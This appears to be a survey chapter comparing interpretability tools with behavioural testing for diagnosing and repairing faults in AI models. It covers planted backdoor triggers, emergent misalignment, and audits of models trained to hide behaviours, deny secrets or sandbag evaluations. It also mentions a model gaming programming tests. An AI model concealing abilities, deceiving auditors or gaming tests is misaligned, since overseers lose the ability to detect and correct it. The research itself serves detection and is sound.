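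To test whether explanations help, researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether people can spot the problem. The best-known early experiments used image classifiers, which are much simpler than today's language models.

### Judging faulty models from attributions

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in a set of training photographs against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could tell empty sky from empty bamboo 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. Attribution maps from 15 methods mostly reflected this. Their similarity to a map of the background's expected influence was between 0.78 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two of the methods scored below 0.1 when compared with a simpler map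 that marked the whole background equally.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most testers noticed that the maps for the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway.

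Testers rejected models with other faults much more firmly. When the training data contained wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. Testers also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. They usually did so because the predictions were visibly wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The maps could hardly have helped with wrong labels, since a mislabelled photograph got much the same map from the faulty network as from one trained with the correct label.

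Every tester saw maps of some kind, so the study can't show how much the maps added to the predictions. The task also suited people with everyday knowledge, such as what a dog looks like. A loan officer, by contrast, can't tell from a refusal alone whether it is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that people without expertise in a task might rely on explanations more.

### Cues that nobody suspects

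In 2022 the same group ran a larger study that included a comparison without explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a network $f$ relied on a cue $c$, they added it to images that the network had not already assigned to the cue's class $j$, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class:

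$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x+c)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1. If the loan developer put the suspect branch's layout on 200 approved applications and her model then refused 180 of them, it would score 0.9.

The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or the results of TCAV. TCAV uses a network's activations to measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

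| Participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV did so with one. The medians look less clear-cut. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A drop from 4 to 3 wouldn't stop a release, but it might make a developer look again. The warning lowered the TCAV group's medians for both models by a point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning may have made people more suspicious without making them better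 at telling the two models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

Attribution maps can also highlight a cue that the network ignores. On hand X-rays, the maps for a faulty network that relied on a hospital tag had a similarity of 0.65–0.81 with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For a sound network that ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46–0.61. When the X-rays had no tag, the two networks' maps looked different with three of the four methods, but a developer has no sound copy of the model to compare with.

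Participants in these studies could look at explanations but couldn't change the images. The researchers tested for reliance on a cue by adding it to images and counting how many predictions changed. A developer who already suspects the layout could use this test, which needs only black-box access, to determine whether the model relies on it. An explanation would be most valuable before she suspects a particular cue, but the tested methods did worst in that situation.

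Later work has refined these results more than replaced them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and concludes that some post hoc methods may detect unknown cues after all. However, people may not see a difference that a statistic can detect. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a cue following the 2020 design and found that a variant combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients was the most promising method for revealing it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in image classifiers that base their predictions on a list of concepts. The study's six sessions are too few to show much about developers in general.

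Showing people similar examples is even simpler. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found that attributions helped people no more than the most similar training images did. The loan developer could start by reading past applications that resemble the puzzling refusals.

### Building inputs that trigger the fault

Attributions explain inputs the developer already has. If none of her applications contains the cue, she needs a way to generate one that does. *Feature synthesis* starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the network's score for a chosen output. If a network has learned to classify any image containing a fork as a cicada, the image it scores highest for "cicada" may start to look like a fork.

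In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve such triggers in an image classifier. Some were small patches, such as a smiley face, some were textures applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and the rest were everyday objects, such as forks. The everyday objects made the classifier give the planted wrong answer 31 to 43 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little reason to suspect a fault.

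The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the patches. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patches better than a simple program that finds edges. The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people about nine synthesis tools. Each person saw the images produced by one tool, or by all nine, and chose the trigger from eight options, a list that a real developer wouldn't have. People who saw images from a single tool chose correctly no more than half the time, whichever tool it was, and none of the tools helped people identify the textures. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so a score of 50 per cent would mean that only about 43 per cent of people had recognised the trigger and the rest had guessed.

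All these tools used the network's weights, but images that strongly activated individual inner neurons were less useful than images that raised the score for the wrong class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that inspecting many neurons turns up distracting patterns. One of the best tools combined internal and behavioural evidence. It used the network's activations to select natural images that resembled the synthetic ones, pasted them into other pictures, and kept those that most often fooled the classifier.

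None of the surveys included a group that worked only from the classifier's behaviour, so the experiment compares internal tools with one another and with guessing. Casper and colleagues also warn that a network learns planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

### Removing a gender cue

Once the developer knows the cause, she could retrain the model on better data or change its internal computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried the internal approach on a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether its subject is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Their repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

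1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's correct answers.
2. Have a person read examples of what activates each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the original data with those features still removed.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50 per cent means that the classifier no longer uses gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

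| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The obvious data-based repair is to train on biographies in which gender doesn't predict the profession. Marks and colleagues included it as an upper limit, and it gave the best result for the worst-performing group. SHIFT came close without any balanced labels. It is meant for developers who can't get such labels, which isn't always possible. Hospitals may, for example, send in images of different diseases from different machines, so that the machine always predicts the diagnosis.

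An even simpler repair is to delete words such as "she" and "his" before training. The paper didn't test this, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, did. A classifier built on another model's word representations reached 92.7 per cent accuracy on unbiased data when gender-related words were removed from its biased training data. The same kind of classifier trained on unbiased data reached 89 per cent. The result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, it shows that the task doesn't require internal evidence, and the critique argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT.

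Deleting words works only if the developer knows which cue to delete. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the cue in advance, but their experiment doesn't test this well, because the people who judged the features had designed the training data and knew that gender was the cue. A better test would follow the 2022 study of spurious cues and give the features to people who hadn't been warned about the cue. The loan developer could try this by asking a colleague who doesn't know about the refusals to read the model's features.

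But she may not need to if she already suspects the form layout. She can print the same applications in several layouts and train the model on all of them, so that layout no longer predicts who repays.

### A fault that spreads

Some faults have no visible connection with the training data that caused them. *Fine-tuning* a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a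 bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To look for the cause, they used *model diffing*, which compares a model before and after training:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature activates.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much their activation rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Push the original model towards each candidate, and keep the features that produce the most misaligned answers.
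4. Push the misaligned models away from those features, and check whether their answers improve.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The pushing in steps 3 and 4 is called *steering*. It changes the activations $h$ at one layer to

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the feature. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. Ten features remained, and they named the most influential one the "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

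They also tried repairing a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Just 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests, and the data could have this effect even if it had nothing to do with alignment. A developer could do this without knowing about sparse autoencoders. Steering is more awkward because someone has to alter the activations every time the model runs, and some answers become incoherent.

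The features are more useful for diagnosis. They explain how training on bad advice about cars could lead a model to suggest bank robbery, which isn't apparent from the training examples. The toxic persona feature also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, sometimes before the models' answers showed any misalignment. That would be a valuable early warning if it also worked on new kinds of training. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice also gave a behavioural clue to the same cause when they wrote in their chain of thought about adopting a "bad boy persona". But they did so only some of the time, and this clue isn't available for models without a chain of thought.

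Wang and colleagues chose the ten strongest of 1,000 candidates, so some large effects were to be expected. They reduced this concern by steering in both directions and on several models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such experiments also need a comparison with random directions. It also argues that a direction extracted from a misaligned model might reflect the damage without having caused it. The study therefore identified its persona directions before any misaligned model had been trained, and compared their effects with those of equally sized sets of random directions.

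Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests the features came from such stories, but researchers would have to train a model without the stories to learn whether that prevents the fault.

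### What changed in an update

Wang and colleagues knew which data they had added, but a bank that gets its model from a supplier may know only that an update made the model refuse more people. Model diffing could also help the bank, but researchers disagree about whether it needs internal evidence.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder and colleagues, makes the case for looking inside. The basic measurement runs the old and new models on the same text and averages the difference in their activations:

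$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_{\text{new}}(x_i)-h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

If $\delta$ reveals what the fine-tuning was about, the developer doesn't have to guess which prompts will bring out the change. But the result is about fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which may leave a clearer trace than an ordinary update that mixes many kinds of data.

The alternative is to have a language model compare the two versions' answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one way to do this. A language model reads an answer from one version alongside several from the other, and lists the properties that only the first answer has. It then groups these properties, summarises them and estimates how much more often each appears. The loan developer might get a report that the new version mentions gaps in employment 20 per cent more often.

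In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this general approach with a method based on sparse autoencoders. They judged the differences each method reported by how well they held up on new data, how interesting they were and how abstract they were. An improved version of the language-model approach performed about as well as the sparse autoencoder and usually found more abstract differences. "Refuses people with irregular income" is more abstract than "uses the word *seasonal* more often", and probably more useful to a developer.

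These findings are compatible. Kempf and colleagues looked for differences in behaviour, which a language model is well suited to finding by reading the answers. Activation differences might reveal training that has not affected any of the sampled answers. A developer investigating a visible change in refusals should therefore start by comparing answers, which is easier and will probably miss little.

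Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder without examining the internals of the model under investigation. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses one to analyse collections of text, including the answers that two models wrote. This analysis requires only black-box access to those two models.

### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

The repairs by Marks and Wang both relied on sparse autoencoders, but these tools have done badly in other comparisons. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the features did no better than raw activations. Barez and colleagues also list known defects, including features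 that never activate, duplicate one another, or change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

DeepMind's result is evidence against sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't show whether internal evidence is better than behavioural evidence, because both methods it compares read activations. Which method is more useful also depends on the task. Training a linear probe for harmful intent requires labelled examples of it, so the developer must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without labels, which is what a developer needs when she doesn't know what is causing a fault.

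The features worked better than single neurons for removing a cue. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender cue. Removing these neurons raised accuracy on profession to only 75.5 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for the features. They also wanted people to judge the neurons, but gave up because almost none made sense to a reader. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most promising where a person has to recognise an unknown cause, and least promising where labelled examples of the cause already exist. However, none of these experiments tested sparse autoencoders with people who didn't know the cause.

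### Repairs from training alone

Many faults already have good behavioural tests, so a developer can try different training methods until the scores improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave this job to AI agents. For each of ten faults, such as deception and flattery, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general ability. The agents' best methods reduced the faults significantly and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

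The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because it sets their best methods against the people's single attempts. It also doesn't test interpretability directly. But the study describes the repairs as training methods and data, and it measured success only by behaviour, so the approach doesn't require an internal explanation of the fault. For faults that a benchmark already captures, a developer may be able to skip the diagnosis. The loan model's refusals are harder, because no public benchmark covers one branch's form layout, and she has to identify the cause before she can write a test for it.

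### Checking that the repair held

A repair may raise a model's score on the test it was designed for but fix little else. The automated researchers' methods therefore also had to work on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A method that passes these tests is less likely to have only taught the model to do well on particular questions.

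An incomplete repair can go unnoticed if people compare only average accuracy. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to the gender cue, and removed those instead of the features that people had judged irrelevant. Both repairs gave an average accuracy of 88.5 per cent on profession, but accuracy for the worst group was 62.9 per cent when the features were chosen automatically and 76.0 per cent when people chose them.

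Retraining a repaired model on the same data risks restoring its reliance on the cue. Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier on biographies in which gender still predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier could have picked up gender through a feature they had missed, but the share of its predictions that matched gender fell slightly, from 54 to 52 per cent.

The loan developer can run similar checks without examining the model's internals. She should first repeat the experiment that identified the fault, putting the suspect layout on approved applications and counting the refusals. If the layout turned 180 of 200 approvals into refusals before the repair and only 3 after it, the layout has lost most of its influence. She should then compare refusals across branches for applicants with similar finances. If one branch still has too many, the model may now be identifying that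 branch by another clue, such as the applicant's postcode.

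## Uncovering hidden behaviour: internal evidence against questioning

Suppose the bank's loan model marks down applicants who used to work for a rival bank. Few applications mention that employer, so the overall refusal rate looks normal and no branch complains. An auditor can question the model, by sending it varied applications and asking for its reasons, or examine its activations. Several research teams have planted hidden behaviours in language models to compare the two approaches.

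### When better questioning would have been enough

Suppose the auditor runs a sparse autoencoder, notices a feature for the rival bank, and works out the rule an hour later. If a few questions to the model would also have revealed the rule, the auditor didn't need the tool. Zhong and colleagues use the term *elicitation confounder* for the problem of crediting an internal tool with information that questioning would also have produced.

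They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the example decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation of them, and $W$ the tool's output. She wants to predict the model's decision $Y$ on a new application $X$. Call the best accuracy anyone could achieve from all this evidence $A_1$, and the best without the tool's output $A_0$. The gain from the tool is never negative, and it has an upper limit:

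$$A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The term $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the decision, beyond what the auditor could already infer from the other evidence. It is measured in nats, and the answer to a yes-or-no question gives about 0.69 nats when both answers are equally likely. Accuracy can't rise if the tool adds no information, and it can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points, if the tool adds 0.005 nats.

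The proof starts with an ideal auditor, who always predicts the likelier decision. If she puts the chance of refusal at 70 per cent, she predicts refusal and is right 70 per cent of the time. A tool can raise her accuracy by no more than the average amount it shifts these probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that shift for a given amount of information.

The actual gain is often well below the limit. Suppose the tool moves her estimate of the chance of refusal from 70 to 90 per cent for a third of applications, and to 60 per cent for the rest. This is about 0.054 nats of information, which gives a maximum gain of 16 percentage points under the formula. But her accuracy stays the same, because both estimates are above 50 per cent and she still predicts a refusal every time.

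The formula also assumes that the auditor makes perfect use of her evidence. A real auditor may overlook a pattern in the example decisions, and a tool could help by drawing her attention to it. So if auditors do better with the tool in an experiment, that doesn't prove the tool found anything missing from the examples.

### Hidden rules with true and false explanations

Pando, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids the elicitation confounder by controlling what each of its 720 small models reveals about its secret rule. The rules determine whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a policy violation. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and another third to give confident explanations that cite only irrelevant fields. For example, a model in the second group whose rule depends on whether logging is off might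 cite the user's authorisation. The remaining models had no training in explanation.

The table shows the percentage of further decisions that the investigator predicted correctly, given ten examples and at most one kind of extra evidence.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
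| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a program searching for rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method that changes how the calculation passes back through the layers, was the best internal tool in every condition. Reading the explanations worked better than relevance patching when they were true, but worse than having only the examples when they were false. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. However, all the methods were tested on the same models and examples, and their order changed little as the number of decisions the investigator saw varied from 3 to 50.

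An auditor rarely knows whether a model's explanations are true. With relevance patching, she would score about 79 per cent whether or not they were. Using the model's stated reasons instead could raise her score by 2.4 points if they were true, or lower it by 5.6 if they were false. Between the two methods, stated reasons would be the better choice only if she thought they were at least 70 per cent likely to be true. Few auditors could be that confident, because self-explanations often leave out a cause that researchers know about.

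The table's last row weakens the case for internal tools. It gives the result for a program that searched for simple rules consistent with the ten decisions and let them vote on each new case. Without any internal evidence, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. It had an advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that form. Even so, the investigator clearly hadn't used all the information in the examples, and relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for that.

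Accuracy also understates how well relevance patching identified the relevant fields. Zhong and colleagues scored each guessed rule from 0 to 100 on whether it named the right fields and no others. For models with no trained explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. The score rose more, by 22.7 points, for rules with four fields, but accuracy hardly rose because such a rule can contain up to 15 separate tests. Ten examples are too few to determine all the cut-offs, even for an investigator who knows which fields matter. Finding the right field may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know whether the loan model uses religion.

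### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much importance each tool gave to each field in 80 of the car-buying models. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field, its value, and whether it was part of the secret rule.

Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19 per cent for plain gradients. It never accounted for more than 2.3 per cent for the tools based on sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Almost half the variation in its scores came from which field was being scored, regardless of whether that field affected the decision.

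These other tools mostly showed what was in the model's input. In the loan model, they would show that an application mentions religion, as a probe would. A gradient measures how much a small change in each field would affect the decision, which is much closer to what the auditor wants to know.

A gradient score is a feature attribution, so it shows which fields matter but not which components use them. Circuit tracing attempts a mechanistic explanation, but it did no better than the examples alone. An auditor could also get much of the information gradients provide without looking inside the model, by taking one application, changing each of its ten fields in turn and observing the decision. Pando rules this out by choosing the ten applications at random. Its results therefore apply best to an auditor who has a fixed set of past decisions and can't run new ones.

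The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tested 78 versions, including many that used sparse autoencoder features or attention patterns. The best one was only 1 or 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new kind of internal evidence that helped.

### Fifty-six models that conceal a behaviour

Pando's investigator can't hold a conversation with the model, but a real auditor usually can. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *AuditBench*, where they planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Pando's. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

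Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using a milder and a stronger method, producing 56 models. Before this secrecy training, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in about 51 per cent of answers to probing questions, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9 per cent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

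The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it named ten candidate behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. Adding any of three black-box tools that get the model to write text outside its usual assistant role made almost no difference when the investigator operated them itself. The success rate rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent when the researchers added *scaffolding* to these tools, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

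The five internal tools helped only on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the milder secrecy method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the milder method. On models trained with the stronger method, results were 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than with chat alone. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

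One tool, which steers the model's activations towards honesty, pulled these averages down, succeeding in only 22.3 per cent of runs overall. On the easiest models it was about 11 points worse than chat, so the other four internal tools must have averaged about 51 per cent there. The best two internal tools were activation oracles and steering based on prompts that tend to bring out confessions. But the best scaffolded black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent on the same models.

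That tool's success also depended on how the model was trained. The tool has the model continue plain text outside any conversation, which suits a model that learned its behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0 per cent implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger secrecy method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

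The comparison slightly favours the scaffolded tools over the internal ones. The scaffolded tools tried many different prompts, and the investigator could suggest what they should cover. Most of the internal tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts. If the loan model represents the rival bank only when an application mentions it, the activations from general prompts may contain no trace of the bank. An internal tool that ran on hundreds of varied applications might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that further work could improve the tools' results.

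Scaffolded black-box tools may also need more access than an outside auditor has. They don't read activations, but some need more control over the input format than an ordinary chat service offers. For an auditor who can use only the chat window, the relevant figure is 35.5 per cent.

### From a clue to the right answer

One of the behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared when someone discussed specific legislation. On the document-trained model with milder secrecy training, the investigator uncovered it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 8 using sparse autoencoder features. The features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias emerged.

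Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools succeeded in 15. Without these results, the two numbers above would make a strong case for sparse autoencoders. The results weaken that case because of the elicitation confounder, as the feature list beat ordinary questioning but lost to better questioning.

In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped. A scaffolded black-box tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

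Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained a clue to the hidden behaviour, without involving the investigator. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three causes for it.

Investigators often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of runs where the plain-text tool came without scaffolding, the investigator never used it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, investigators with the unscaffolded version succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time.

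Tools could also distract investigators. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which investigators wasted effort pursuing. Petri, a black-box auditing program that runs a model through many prepared scenarios, had a similar effect. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

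Finally, an investigator could see the right clue without drawing the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never checked for cheating. The same happened with black-box clues. Another model became drastically more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

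The investigator's limited capability is unlikely to fully explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might narrow the gap. But when Karvonen and colleagues gave the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 three kinds of internal evidence about natural behaviours, its predictions did not improve. They also had Claude Fable 5, another strong model, adjust the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

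### Secrets that a model uses but denies

The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment that gave the investigator a much narrower task. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three groups of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One group gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender. The investigator was a small language model that knew what kind of secret to look for.

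When the questions asked for the secret directly, black-box techniques let the investigator identify the encoded instruction and the user's gender each more than 90 per cent of the time. Internal tools also improved its guesses, but by less. No technique worked well on the secret word, though black-box techniques did better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

The researchers think internal tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which may leave no trace of it in the activations. The tools helped more on ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to answer. So an auditor may learn more by reading the loan model's activations while it assesses a former employee of the rival bank than while she asks it, "Do you treat former employees of the rival bank differently?"

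As a control, the researchers applied the same internal tools to the original model, which had never learned the secret. The results didn't help the investigator, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The improvement on the trained models therefore came from what they had learned, not just from giving the investigator more text.

### Models that conceal an ability

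The behaviours in these experiments all affect some of the model's answers, so an investigator who tries enough inputs might see them. A model that is *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability during tests, can be much harder to catch by questioning, because its wrong answers may look exactly like those of a weaker model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming, using varied prompts, probes for deception and the models' answers to standard tests.

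It classified only one of the five correctly, which is worse than chance. It suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reproduce the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its mistakes were those of a real, weaker model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in them. Changing the prompts did not help either, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task.

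The best evidence against Cedar came from probes of the model's internals, which the auditors had trained to distinguish a model told to act honestly from one told to act dishonestly. Cedar's scores were raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so the tool-to-agent gap evidently affects people too. Double negatives had set off the probes on two models, one of them harmless, and a poorly chosen baseline had made another harmless model look suspicious.

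Their caution was partly justified. To test the probes, the auditors told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for Oak, the other sandbagging model, so they were right to ignore that probe. Looking more closely at which words triggered the probes on Cedar might have made them more confident, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that it could have been conclusive.

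The rules also favoured internal evidence. The team that prepared the models was allowed to train them to defeat the black-box methods it expected, but not to defeat probes. A malicious developer would face no such restriction. In a practice game with simpler models, black-box methods caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms, so questioning can work against some kinds of concealment. The two games included only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often either approach would succeed.

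### Training a model to reveal itself

In a second phase of the game, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned each model on a single correct answer to a test question and then reran the test, though they did not get to one of the five. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, so the auditors correctly identified it. They also cleared one of the harmless models they had suspected, but they became less suspicious of Oak. In the end they classified two of the five models correctly.

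Oak concealed only its ability to solve computer security exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on one example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The method also produced a false alarm when one harmless model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. Developers who want to measure their models' full abilities may not need to know which ones were sandbagging, since they can train every model on an example before testing. The researchers recommend this as a short-term measure.

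Fine-tuning normally requires access to the weights, but the evidence it produces is behavioural. The auditors changed Cedar and watched what happened to its answers. They didn't have to find the part of the model responsible for sandbagging, and they didn't learn anything about how it worked. This is a reason to give auditors more than black-box access, even if they never produce a mechanistic explanation.

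The approach may extend beyond concealed abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it, and the examples don't have to resemble the behaviour closely. So far the evidence comes from controlled settings, and nobody has compared the technique with other auditing methods.

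### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

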